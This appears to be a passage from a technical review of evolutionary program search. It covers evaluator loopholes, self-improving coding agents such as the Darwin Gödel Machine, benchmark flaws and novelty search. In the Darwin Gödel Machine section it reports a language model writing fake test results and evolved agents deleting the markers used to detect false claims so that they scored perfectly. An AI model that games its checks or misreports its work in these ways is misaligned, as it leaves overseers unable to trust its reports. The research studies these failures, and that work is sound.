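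The comparison also favours sampling, as Oved and colleagues acknowledge. It stops when the 8,000 independent samples run out, so it includes only about a fifth of what the evolutionary runs produced. At that point, doubling the number of independent samples improved the best score by less than 0.5% on three tasks and by at most 3.6% on any task. The evolutionary scores were still rising, so evolution's advantage may be greater with a larger budget.

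The results also depend on the language model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, evolution again did much better on Heilbronn than on circle packing. But with Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution's advantage on the three systems tasks averaged 30% at equal token cost, including 53% to 59% on Cloudcast. None of the 118 winning Gemini programs audited on transaction scheduling used the exploit. An evaluator that seems sound with one model can therefore fail with another on the same task.

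### Loopholes in mathematical checkers

Georgiev and colleagues observed what they call a "cheating phenomenon" even in mathematics, where a computer can often check exactly whether an object has the right properties. It arose partly because some evaluators checked a condition only at certain points when it had to hold everywhere. For example, x² − x is zero or positive at every whole number but equals −1/4 at x = 1/2, so a checker that tested only whole numbers would wrongly accept it as never negative.

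Rounding and tolerance create similar problems. Paul Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. Georgiev and colleagues searched for a counterexample by measuring how nearly equal the distances were. A program could have improved this measure by moving some points very close together, so the researchers divided the error by the square of the shortest side, which made such crowding worsen the score. The search found no counterexample.

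In another problem, the aim was to arrange seven infinitely long cylinders of equal radius so that each touches all the others. Numerical error might make nearly parallel cylinders seem to touch, so the evaluator required every contact to lie within a fixed cube.

An exact checker can also test the wrong set of cases. Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that cover an n × n grid except for one square in each row and column. The prompt asked the language model for a program that worked for every n, but the evaluator scored programs only on perfect squares, such as 25 and 36. Only these scores determined which programs survived, and the search found programs that were optimal for perfect squares. When the researchers tested one of these programs on other values of n, it gave inconsistent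 results.

### Results that survived checking

Despite these loopholes, the same loop has produced results that mathematicians can verify. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) reports that FunSearch found cap sets (collections of points with no three in a line) that beat the best known bounds. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result for 23 of Georgiev and colleagues' 67 problems and matched it on 36. Gómez-Serrano told the magazine that an expert could have obtained any one of the results in a few months.

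One of the improvements is easy to check. The task was to choose as many points as possible on a 64 × 64 grid so that no three form an isosceles triangle. The previous record was 110 points, and AlphaEvolve found 112 after a few days, with advice from the researchers about the likely symmetry. A short program can check all 227,920 sets of three points by comparing squared distances, which are whole numbers, so there is no rounding error.

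Some constructions come in infinite families, so nobody can check every member individually. For one family of point sets in three dimensions, Georgiev and colleagues used another AI system, Deep Think, to write a proof. A third system, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. The proofs in four and five dimensions were not suitable for this translation, so the researchers checked them by hand.

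Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n^ω operations for large n, and the smallest possible ω is a central open question in computer science. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) lowered the best upper bound on ω from 2.371339 to 2.371177. The team's own optimisation method achieved about 60% of this improvement, and AlphaEvolve achieved the rest by refining the method.

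AlphaEvolve was very unlikely to produce a false bound here without someone noticing. By an earlier theorem, any set of numbers that satisfies certain constraints proves a bound on ω, so a poor optimiser can only weaken the bound. One quantity in the constraints has no exact formula, so Dupont and colleagues replaced it with an upper limit, which can weaken the final bound but not invalidate it. They then certified the result separately from the search.

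### What made the evaluators hard to exploit

In the strongest cases, the evaluator received an explicit object and calculated the score itself. In the circle-packing example from *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), the program proposes only the centres, and the evaluator rejects malformed output and calculates the radius. Cloudcast's evaluator failed because it relied on prices supplied by the program it was testing.

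Invalid objects must also earn no credit. For several problems, Georgiev and colleagues gave invalid objects a score of minus infinity, so no gain elsewhere could make up for a broken rule. Poudel and colleagues changed their evaluator to reject any program that kept the wrong number of tokens, instead of giving it a low score.

The IBM audit provides some evidence that such checks work. The same search methods and language model produced exploits on all three systems tasks, but the audit found none in 240 runs on the geometry problems, where the evaluators validated the output. The tasks differ in other ways, so the checks may not fully explain the result.

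Strict checks can make the search harder. In the cylinder problem, an evaluator could count how many pairs touch exactly, but most small adjustments would leave that number unchanged. Georgiev and colleagues had more success with a score based on the distances between cylinders, which rewards near misses. The search reached a total error of about 10⁻²³ for seven cylinders, though Georgiev and colleagues say that rigorously proving they touch would require further work. A score that rewards near misses can safely guide the search if the result must pass a stricter test before it is accepted.

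Designing a good evaluator can take most of the effort. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), another mathematical study with AlphaEvolve, reports that the most time-consuming part was revising the evaluator and related design choices until they matched the mathematical goal. Georgiev and colleagues usually set up a problem within a few hours, but many of their problems already asked for the largest or smallest value of a quantity. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* states that a mathematical discovery by AI needs either a proof that a computer can check or an expert to certify it.

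A test that weaker search methods have not exploited can still be exploited by a stronger one. Dharna and colleagues describe agents that learned the game NetHack with rewards based on a language model's judgement of progress. The agents passed a test for reaching a character called the Oracle in 40% of attempts, which earlier methods had rarely managed. They passed by eating a mould that causes hallucinations and waiting until a nearby monster looked like the Oracle. Earlier methods had not found this exploit, and the researchers suspected that theirs did because it explored more effectively.

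For most AI systems, even a valid score is only a proxy. Poudel and colleagues' policy, FRC, beat the strongest competing method by 15.4 points on RULER with one of the models tested, when both discarded 88% of the cache. Evolution contributed little to this lead directly, since the final search started from a program that already scored about 91.2 at a slightly lower compression level and raised the score to 91.4. FRC also did worse than a simpler method at answering questions about long documents. It kept the right number of tokens there too, but RULER had rewarded it for keeping tokens that help retrieve specific facts.

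## Does an agent's benchmark score show which version to build on?

An evolutionary search uses fitness to choose which candidates to change along the way and which one to return at the end. A score that works well for choosing the final candidate may be a poor guide to which candidates to change. This matters especially for AI agents that rewrite their own code, because they must both solve tasks well and produce better versions of themselves.

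Jürgen Schmidhuber described an ideal program of this kind in 2003. His Gödel machine changes its own code only when it can prove that the change will increase its expected success. Practical AI systems can't produce such proofs, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses benchmark tests instead.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Each candidate in the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) is a coding agent, which consists of a language model and the Python code that lets it read, write and run programs. The search changes this code but not the model's weights. The first agent had one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files.

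The main benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that users reported in open-source Python projects. An agent receives the report and the project's code, and has to write a change that passes tests it can't see. One iteration of the search works as follows:

1. The system draws a parent from an archive of past agents. An agent's chance rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has, but never reaches zero.
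2. The system analyses the parent's benchmark logs and proposes a feature to add.
3. The parent adds the feature to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 tasks and, if it can still edit code, 50 more. If it solves over 40% of the 60 and ranks among the top two agents so far, it attempts another 140.
5. The child enters the archive if it still works, even if its score is low.

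The share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% over 80 iterations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which took about two weeks. The useful changes included a tool that replaces one piece of text instead of rewriting a whole file, and a routine that makes several attempts at a task and has a model choose the best.

Zhang and colleagues' best agent solved 38.0% of the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, but only 30.7% of the full set of 225 programming exercises in several languages. The first agent had scored about 14% on both. Either overfitting to the 50 tasks or luck could explain the gap, since a score of 38% on 50 tasks has a standard error of about 7 points.

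Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts removed.

| Version | Parent | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Any agent in the archive, with the odds described above | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Greedy | Always the agent with the highest score | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive | Always the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| No self-modification | Any agent in the archive, but the first agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |

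The version without an archive made little or no progress, because one bad change handicapped every later agent. The greedy version, which always built on the highest-scoring agent, is a better test of whether to trust the score. It fell short of the full system by about as much as the version that could not improve its own editing. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the greedy version's 30.0% is unlikely to be ordinary variation between runs.

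Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, at iterations 4 and 56, scored below their own parents. Some of each dip may have been measurement error, because a score of about 30% on 60 tasks has a standard error of 6 points. A greedy search would have passed over both agents either way, because it selects by measured score.

### An agent that removed the evidence

In long sessions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote a command and its result as plain text without running the command. One log listed six passing tests that had never run. The false log then became part of the model's context, so the agent went on as if its code had passed the tests.

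Zhang and colleagues used the DGM to try to reduce these false claims. They tested each agent on three SWE-bench tasks. The first part of the score for each task, from 0 to 1, depended on whether the log contained a false claim. The scoring function detected false claims using markers that the team had added to tool use. A second part could raise the score to as much as 2, but it counted only if there were no false claims.

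Sakana AI, which developed the system with researchers at the University of British Columbia, reports in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that many versions did address the problem. Others removed the markers, despite explicit instructions not to. One of these achieved a perfect score because the scoring function could no longer detect false claims.

Zhang and colleagues call this objective hacking, and Sakana AI describes it as hacking the reward function. The team caught it because the archive records every change to the code. Sakana AI considers this case easy to detect but says preventing such attempts needs more work.

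Like Cloudcast's evaluator, the scoring function relied on evidence that the agent could alter. In the DGM, the problem can also spread through self-modification, because an agent with a perfect score is more likely to be chosen as a parent and its children inherit code without the markers. Those children can also score well whether or not they make false claims.

Even with the markers intact, three tasks are a weak test. If an agent had an independent 20% chance of making false claims on each task, it would have a 51% chance of making none on all three. Zhang and colleagues chose three because they expected an agent that made false claims on one task to make them on others.

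### Judging an agent by its descendants

The DGM favours parents with high scores, on the assumption that an agent that is better at coding will also be better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* and proposed a different way to choose parents. Their system, first released in October 2025, evaluates an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants.

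They define an agent's clade-metaproductivity, or CMP, as the expected score of the best agent in its clade when the search ends:

CMP(a) = E[max U(a′)], taken over every a′ in the clade of a

Here U is the average success on the benchmark, so it corresponds to the F used earlier. Nobody knows the final clade in advance, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) estimates CMP from the clade so far, dividing the number of tests its members have passed by the number they have taken. The table gives an invented example with two agents, each with two children.

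| Agent | Passed itself | Passed by its children | Estimated CMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 of 60 (50%) | 6 of 40 (15%) | 36% |
| B | 24 of 60 (40%) | 18 of 40 (45%) | 42% |

Agent A has the highest score of all six agents, but agent B has the higher estimate. HGM doesn't simply take the highest estimate. For each agent it draws a random number from the distribution

Beta(τ(1 + s), τ(1 + f))

where s and f are the clade's passes and failures, and τ is the total budget divided by the budget that remains. The agent with the highest draw becomes the next parent. Between these two, B would win about 81% of draws at the start and 89% with half the budget left. If the draws used each agent's own results instead, A would win about 86% at the start.

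HGM also separates testing from reproduction. The DGM tests each working child immediately, while HGM chooses after every test whether to run another or create a new agent. HGM gives more tests to agents that have done well on their own tests. This partly corrects a weakness in its estimate of CMP, which averages results across a clade even though CMP depends on the clade's best member. A clade with one excellent agent and nine poor ones has a high CMP, but its estimate would be low if all ten took the same number of tests.

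Wang and colleagues prove that a search with access to every agent's true CMP could reproduce the Gödel machine's decisions. They assume that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable and that searching for proofs uses no resources. They don't prove that the estimated CMP is close to the true value.

### How well scores predicted descendants

To measure this, Wang and colleagues ran three systems and then examined the agents in each tree. They compared the measure that guided each system's search with the best score among an agent's descendants, excluding the agent itself. For HGM they also excluded the branch containing the best descendant, because otherwise the estimate would have included the result it was meant to predict. The third system was SICA, an earlier self-improving agent that builds on its best version. The table gives the correlations weighted by the number of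 tests behind each prediction, with unweighted values in brackets.

| System | Guide | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | Agent's own score | 0.44 (0.44) | 0.27 (0.27) |
| DGM | Agent's own score | 0.29 (0.41) | 0.38 (0.36) |
| HGM | Clade estimate | 0.78 (0.51) | 0.63 (0.87) |

An agent's own score was a weak guide in all four cases. The advantage of the clade estimate is less certain. Without the weighting, its advantage on SWE-bench shrinks to a correlation of 0.51 against 0.44, and the correlations come from different trees, each with few agents. The estimate also uses results from some of an agent's descendants. A new agent has no descendants, so HGM also has to rely on the agent's own score.

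This mismatch is a form of deception in the choice of parents. Misspecification can't explain it, because the search uses the same benchmark to rank parents and evaluate the final agent. If agent A scores higher than agent B, but A's descendants stagnate while B's keep improving, building on A leads away from the best result even when every score is exact. The positive correlations mean that higher-scoring agents are still better to build on, on average, but scores mislead in particular cases, such as the two low-scoring ancestors in the DGM's run.

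Measurement error could explain some of the same evidence. HGM creates a new agent whenever the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. A run of 800 tests therefore produces about 55 agents with an average of 15 tests each, and a score from 15 tests has a standard error of up to 13 percentage points. Pooling a clade's results reduces this error, so a clade estimate could predict better than an agent's own score even if the ability to code and the ability to improve were the same. Testing the same agents many more times would help distinguish the two explanations.

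### Did better parents produce better agents?

Wang and colleagues gave all three systems the same starting agent and a budget of 800 tests.

| Benchmark | Start | SICA | DGM | HGM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, 60 tasks | 40.0% | 50.0% | 53.3% | 56.7% |
| Polyglot | 20.3% | 25.4% | 27.1% | 30.5% |

HGM came first on both, but its lead over the DGM was only about two tasks each time. SICA also ran into repeated errors on SWE-bench after 360 tests. HGM used 517 hours of processor time on SWE-bench, compared with the DGM's 1,231, but it runs many tests and modifications in parallel, so its choice of parents doesn't account for all of the saving. That choice may not account for all of the higher score either, because HGM could try many more designs than the 13 agents that 800 tests would cover at 60 tests each.

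A longer run gives stronger evidence that the evolved agents improved. With 8,000 tests on all 500 tasks, HGM raised the score of an agent using GPT-5 mini from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tested the resulting agent on the 207 tasks in the related SWE-bench Lite set that the search had not used. It solved 40.1% of them. With the same model, its starting agent solved 34.8%, and SWE-agent, a leading human design, solved 39.6%, one task fewer than the evolved agent.

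In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) reran HGM as a baseline for their own system. With a smaller open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and 200 tests, HGM's score rose from 68.3% to 73.3% on the 60 SWE-bench tasks and from 50.8% to 77.9% on Polyglot. These results support the claim that HGM improves agents, but they don't test the choice of parents, because Liu and colleagues compared HGM with the DGM only in a simulation.

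Their system keeps HGM's rule for choosing parents but changes how agents edit themselves. A parent can compare its logs from two tasks, or compare its attempt at a task with that of an agent from another line. The system reached 78.3% on SWE-bench and 93.2% on Polyglot. Without the comparison between lines, it scored 74.6% on Polyglot, lower than plain HGM, even though it still had one more kind of edit to choose from than HGM. Differences of 3 points between single runs may therefore be chance. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that cost limited the number of runs.

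### Separating the worker from the improver

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that the DGM's assumption is most plausible for coding, where solving a task and modifying an agent both mean writing code. If the benchmark tested poetry, an agent that wrote better poems would not necessarily be better at modifying its own program. They also note that the DGM's step for proposing new features is fixed, so the system can't improve it.

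A hyperagent is a single program that contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which can modify any part of the program, including itself. Hyperagents improved about as much as the DGM on Polyglot. They also improved at predicting whether reviewers would accept research papers and at designing rewards for robots, two tasks on which the original DGM did poorly unless researchers customised it.

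Zhang, Zhao and colleagues used hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robotics to develop agents for grading mathematical proofs. The transferred hyperagents still produced better agents, and nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent. Skill at improving agents can therefore carry over to a new field without much help from skill at the original tasks.

In the main experiments, the system still chose parents by task score, but was less likely to choose those that already had many working children. A better meta agent gained an advantage only if its own task agent scored well or its descendants later did. Making the meta agent editable does not by itself make task score a better guide to which meta agent to keep. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues report preliminary experiments in which the system could also change its rule for choosing parents. They say their results do not establish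 self-accelerating improvement.

*Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes another system, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which part of the evaluation evolves. A reviewer agent judges work on each Polyglot task before the full test, and it evolves together with the coding agent. The reviewer is a surrogate for the full test, so its usefulness depends on whether its judgements keep predicting the test's results as both agents change.

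### What does SWE-bench Verified measure?

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The company chose problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For one problem, they required a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't specify. In one case, the tests covered three faults but the description covered only one. Another 5.1% of the problems had other flaws.

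The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only problems that a model often failed. The audit examined 138 of the 500 problems and found 82 flawed, which is 16.4% of the benchmark. It did not examine the other 362. An agent that failed all 82 flawed problems and solved everything else would score 83.6%.

Tests that reject correct work lower an agent's score, but they don't affect the choice between two agents that both fail them. The DGM's best agent scored 50% and HGM's scored 61.4%, so both still had many problems with sound tests left to solve. The flaws matter more at higher scores. The best published score had reached 80.9% by the time of the audit, and above 83.6% an agent can improve only by passing flawed tests. Selection would then favour agents that guess unstated requirements or remember the original solution.

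OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it used knowledge of a later release of the software to identify a parameter that the description didn't require.

Memorised solutions can't easily explain the gains within a DGM or HGM run, because the first and last agents used the same fixed model. An evolved change could still help the model make better use of what it remembers, for example by prompting it to recall how the project later developed. The audit did not cover evolved agents, so it provides no evidence either way.

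The audit also wasn't designed to find tests that accept wrong solutions, which are the more direct source of exploits. Such tests make a problem easier to pass, so problems with them would tend to be among those that o3 solved consistently, which OpenAI left out of the audit.

Testing an agent on other benchmarks or with other models can show whether its improvement extends beyond the setting in which it was selected. Results so far are mixed. The DGM agent that evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent. Another DGM agent, evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini, gained only about three tasks out of 225 when Zhang and colleagues switched it to either of two Claude models. In Liu and colleagues' rerun of HGM, the agent that had gained 27 points on Polyglot fell from 16.7% to 13.3% on tasks from SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark that OpenAI now recommends.

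## Does rewarding novelty or diversity get past deception?

The Darwin Gödel Machine kept low-scoring agents in its archive because they might have better descendants than the top-scoring agent. Novelty search goes further and ignores fitness when choosing parents. Lehman and Stanley, who introduced the method in 2008, argued that a deceptive fitness function can't mislead a search that doesn't use it.

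### How novelty search works

The designer first chooses a behaviour descriptor, a list of numbers that summarises what a candidate did. For a robot in a maze, the descriptor might be the position where the robot stopped. The novelty of a candidate x is its average distance from the k candidates whose behaviour was most similar:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ), summed from i = 1 to k

where μᵢ is the i-th nearest neighbour and dist is the distance between two descriptors. The neighbours come from the current population and from an archive of past candidates. A new candidate enters the archive if its novelty is above a threshold. Because the archive keeps a record of old behaviours, the search gains little by returning to them.

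Suppose k is 2, and earlier robots stopped 1, 2, 3 and 10 metres along a corridor. A robot that stops at 2.5 metres is half a metre from each of its two nearest neighbours, so its novelty is 0.5. One that stops at 15 metres is 5 and 12 metres from its nearest neighbours, so its novelty is 8.5. The second robot is more likely to reproduce, even if the goal is at 2.6 metres.

The rest of the evolutionary algorithm stays the same. The designer still has to test each candidate against the goal to know when to stop, but the result doesn't affect which candidates reproduce.

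Novelty search differs from trying every possible network, because many networks make a robot stop in the same place. Lehman and Stanley also used NEAT, which starts with small networks and gradually adds to them, so the search tends to find simple behaviours first. A two-legged robot can be rewarded for falling over in new ways, but once the search has found most of these, the robot has to stay upright for longer to do something new.

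### Mazes and walking robots

Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search on a simulated robot that could sense nearby walls and the direction of the goal. The fitness function was a constant minus the robot's straight-line distance from the goal at the end of the test. The mazes had dead ends close to the goal, which made this function deceptive. Novelty search used the robot's final position as its descriptor. A third version chose parents at random. Each version ran 40 times per maze, with up to 250,000 evaluations per run.

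| Parents chosen by | Medium maze: runs solved | Average evaluations | Hard maze: runs solved | Average evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | 40 | 56,334 | 3 | – |
| Novelty | 40 | 18,274 | 39 | 35,109 |
| Random choice | 21 | – | 4 | – |

On the hard maze, selecting by fitness worked no better than selecting at random. Novelty search used the same algorithm, NEAT, with the same settings, so the fitness function caused the failure. NEAT already protects diversity by making different networks compete less with each other, but this was not enough to get past the dead ends.

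The second task was to make a two-legged robot walk as far as possible in 15 simulated seconds. The descriptor recorded the position of the robot's centre of mass once a second. Over 50 runs, the best walkers from novelty search travelled 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for fitness-based search. The longest walk was 13.7 metres for novelty search and 6.8 metres for fitness-based search. More than 40% of the fitness-based runs settled on robots that took fewer than four steps, probably because lunging forward scores better than an unsteady first attempt at a walking rhythm.

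Lehman and Stanley then removed two outer walls from the hard maze, so that robots could wander into empty space. Novelty search solved this version in only 5 of 100 runs. A robot could now score as novel by stopping somewhere new outside, without learning anything about the maze. Fitness-based search did no better, with 2 successes in 100.

Novelty search can still work when there are many possible behaviours. Lehman and Stanley returned to the enclosed maze and recorded the robot's position 200 times per test, which gave a descriptor of 400 numbers. Performance did not fall significantly. The long descriptor allowed for far more behaviours in principle, but the walls still limited where the robot could go. Removing the walls created an unlimited supply of new behaviours that were easy to reach but useless for the task.

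Novelty search still worked with a less detailed descriptor, as long as the descriptor distinguished between distant places. With a grid of only 16 squares, it took about three times as many evaluations but still solved the maze. When Lehman and Stanley used the fitness score itself as the descriptor, novelty search solved the maze in only 11 of 40 runs. Two robots at the same distance from the goal then counted as identical, even if one was in a dead end and the other was on the right path.

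### Habits, pictures and stepping stones

A stepping stone is a candidate that leads to a good solution but may not be good itself. Evolving a network that can learn often requires stepping stones that score badly. In a T-maze, for example, a robot walks up a corridor and turns left or right. One arm holds a large reward and the other a small one, and the experimenter sometimes swaps them. Suppose the rewards are 1 and 0.1, and the experimenter swaps them halfway through 20 trials.

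| Behaviour | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Always goes to the arm that starts with the large reward | 11.0 |
| Changes arms after a large reward, stays after a small one | 3.8 |
| Stays after a large reward, changes arms after a small one | 19.1 |

The second robot responds to reward in exactly the wrong way, but reversing that response would turn it into the third, which has the best score. Selection on total reward would discard the second robot in favour of the one with a fixed habit. Sebastian Risi and colleagues studied this trap in 2009 and found that novelty search could escape it. Lehman and Stanley cite that study and an independent one by Soltoggio and Jones as evidence that rewarding novel behaviour helps to evolve networks that learn.

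Picbreeder, a website where people breed pictures, provides a different kind of evidence. A visitor picks the images they like from a small set, the site produces variations on them, and other visitors can continue from the result. Stanley once bred a picture of a car from another user's picture of an alien face, whose eyes became the wheels. In 2011, Brian Woolley and Stanley used an automatic search to try to reproduce images that users had bred, scoring each candidate by its resemblance to the target. The search usually failed, even though it drew images with the same kind of network as Picbreeder.

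This is good evidence that resemblance to a picture is a poor guide to its ancestors. Someone who wanted a car would have had no reason to keep an alien face. But the comparison with the website's users is uneven. Woolley and Stanley chose specific targets from pictures that had already turned out well, while the users could succeed with any interesting picture, which is easier. The users also selected images by their own taste, so Picbreeder doesn't show that rewarding novelty alone would have produced the same pictures.

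### Keeping the best of each kind

Once novelty search has found a solution, it doesn't select for improvements to it unless they also count as new behaviour. Lehman and Stanley describe a replication of their maze experiment by Jean-Baptiste Mouret in which rewarding novelty alone solved the task fastest, but rewarding both novelty and fitness produced more exact solutions.

Quality-diversity search combines the two by making candidates compete only with others that behave similarly. The best-known version is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015. It divides the range of possible descriptors into cells and stores at most one candidate in each. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes the procedure, which starts by placing some random candidates in the archive and then repeats four steps:

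1. Pick a stored candidate at random.
2. Make an altered copy of it.
3. Measure the copy's fitness and behaviour.
4. Store the copy if its cell is empty or if it scores higher than the candidate already there.

The archive keeps a low-scoring candidate as long as no higher-scoring candidate has the same kind of behaviour, so it can contain a path through a region of low fitness.

The 20-bit trap shows how much difference this can make. The (1+1) EA, which keeps only its best string, needs about 10²⁶ evaluations to get from all zeros to the optimum of all ones. Suppose MAP-Elites instead has 21 cells, one for each possible number of ones. It can move from one cell to the next by flipping a single zero, and it never throws away an occupied cell's only string. With the usual mutation rate, the expected time to reach all ones is at most

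21 · 20e · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/20) ≈ 4,100 evaluations

On OneMax, where fitness rises with the number of ones, the same bound applies to MAP-Elites, while the (1+1) EA needs at most 196 evaluations. MAP-Elites uses most of the extra evaluations to copy strings far from the optimum. *Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms* (2023) proves bounds for a simple quality diversity algorithm and shows that they are tight on OneMax, so the algorithm does need the extra evaluations.

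The benefit on the trap depends on the descriptor. Suppose the designer uses only two cells, one for strings that start with 0 and one for strings that start with 1. The first cell fills with all zeros and the second with a one followed by 19 zeros. The archive is still diverse by the designer's measure, but it no longer contains the intermediate strings that lead to all ones. The search then has to flip the other 19 bits at once, which takes about 10²⁵ evaluations.

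### What the proofs assume

Qian, Xue and Wang (2024), in *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization*, asked whether diversity helps to find a single good solution. One of their problems is set cover, which involves choosing sets from a list so that together they contain all m required elements at the lowest total cost. They compared MAP-Elites with the (μ+1)-EA, which keeps the μ best candidates and produces one child at a time. To make the comparison fair, they set the (μ+1)-EA's population size to the number of cells in MAP-Elites and kept the other settings the same.

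MAP-Elites provably finds a solution costing at most ln m + 1 times the minimum in polynomial expected time. On at least one instance, the (μ+1)-EA provably needs at least exponential expected time to get within a factor of 2^(m+1)/m of the minimum. With m = 20 elements, the first factor is about 4 and the second is about 105,000.

An invented example shows how such a gap can arise. One set contains all 20 elements and costs 2²¹, and 20 other sets contain a different element each and cost 1 each. The cheapest way to cover every element is to choose the 20 small sets, for a total cost of 20. If an incomplete cover always ranks below a complete one, a population that keeps only its best members soon fills with copies of the expensive set. To improve, it has to drop that set and add all 20 small ones in the same step. An archive with a cell for each number of elements covered keeps the cheapest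 way to cover that many, so it can add the small sets one at a time.

The theorem about the (μ+1)-EA needs only one bad instance, so it doesn't show that MAP-Elites is faster than the (μ+1)-EA on most set-cover problems. A simple greedy method, which repeatedly picks the set with the lowest cost per newly covered element, matches MAP-Elites' guarantee of ln m + 1.

Some problems divide naturally into suitable cells. In *Theoretical Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms for a Classical Path Planning Problem*, Dang, Neumann and colleagues (2024) studied how to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, giving each pair its own cell. Any section of a shortest route is itself a shortest route between its two ends, so the solution in one cell is built from solutions to others. For n points, mutation alone takes on the order of n⁴ evaluations in the worst case, while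 crossover that joins only routes with a shared endpoint takes at most on the order of n³ log n.

Both proofs rely on the cells preserving stepping stones and on F measuring exactly what the designer wants. Someone designing an AI agent knows much less about which weak candidates will lead to strong ones. In the path problem, a designer can tell from the problem statement which descriptor to use. For a coding agent, the descriptor might be the length of its program, the tools it uses or the kinds of tasks it solves, but none of these is guaranteed to separate the weak candidates that lead to strong ones from those that don't.

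### Can a search learn its own descriptor?

Coiffard, Templier and Cully (2025), in *Overcoming Deceptiveness in Fitness Optimization with Unsupervised Quality-Diversity*, compared three descriptors for MAP-Elites on a simulated robot in a maze. MAP-Elites solved the maze within 200,000 evaluations when the descriptor was the robot's final position. It needed about 900,000 when the descriptor was the average readings from the robot's laser sensors, and it was ineffective when the descriptor was the share of time that the robot's bumpers touched a wall.

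Their own method, AURORA-XCon, learns a descriptor during the search. A neural network compresses the record of what the robot sensed or did into a few numbers. For training, the algorithm takes a candidate a, a second candidate p with similar fitness, and a third candidate n with less similar fitness. It adjusts the network so that

d(a, p) + m < d(a, n)

where d is the distance between two descriptors and m is a margin. At regular intervals, the algorithm also deletes 95% of the archive at random, sparing the candidate with the highest fitness. This stops early, poor candidates from having too much influence on the descriptor.

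The table shows the median of the best scores from 20 runs of a million evaluations each. TD3 is a reinforcement learning method. Walker and HalfCheetah reward simulated robots for moving forward. The other two tasks are deceptive mazes in which the best possible score is 0.

| Task | Genetic algorithm | TD3 | MAP-Elites, hand-chosen descriptor | AURORA-XCon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 1,345 | 3,275 | 3,809 | 5,115 |
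| HalfCheetah | 4,722 | 5,037 | 6,713 | 6,951 |
| AntMaze | −15.8 | −15.9 | −3.8 | −3.2 |
| Kheperax maze | −12.1 | Not run | 0 | 0 |

The maze results are clear evidence that diversity can overcome deception, since the methods that didn't seek diversity stayed far from the goal. On the first three tasks, gradient estimates from reinforcement learning also helped the quality-diversity methods. But TD3 used such estimates too, with about 170 times as many training updates, and still got stuck in AntMaze.

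A learned descriptor did not always beat a hand-chosen one. On the Kheperax maze, AURORA-XCon needed three times as many evaluations as MAP-Elites with the robot's final position as its descriptor. An earlier version, AURORA, learned its descriptor without using fitness and needed 1.5 times as many as MAP-Elites. Training on fitness helped the walking robots but slowed the search in this maze, probably because it groups together robots that are in different places but equally far from the goal. Fitness was a poor descriptor for Lehman and Stanley for the same reason.

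Even a good descriptor can be hard to divide into cells. A descriptor that records a robot's position at 30 moments has 60 numbers. Splitting the range of each number in two would create 2⁶⁰ cells, or about a billion billion, and most would describe paths the robot could not take. *Dominated Novelty Search* (Bahlous-Boldi, Janmohamed and colleagues, 2025) does away with cells. Its algorithm scores each candidate by its average distance from the k most similar candidates that have higher fitness, and keeps those with the highest scores. The fittest candidate has an infinite score, so it always survives.

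For example, suppose k is 1 and three candidates have fitness values of 90, 80 and 50, with descriptors of 0, 1 and 10. The first is safe because no candidate is fitter. The second is 1 away from its nearest fitter candidate, and the third is 9 away. If there is room for two, the algorithm keeps the first and third. It drops the second, even though it is fitter than the third, because it is too similar to the first.

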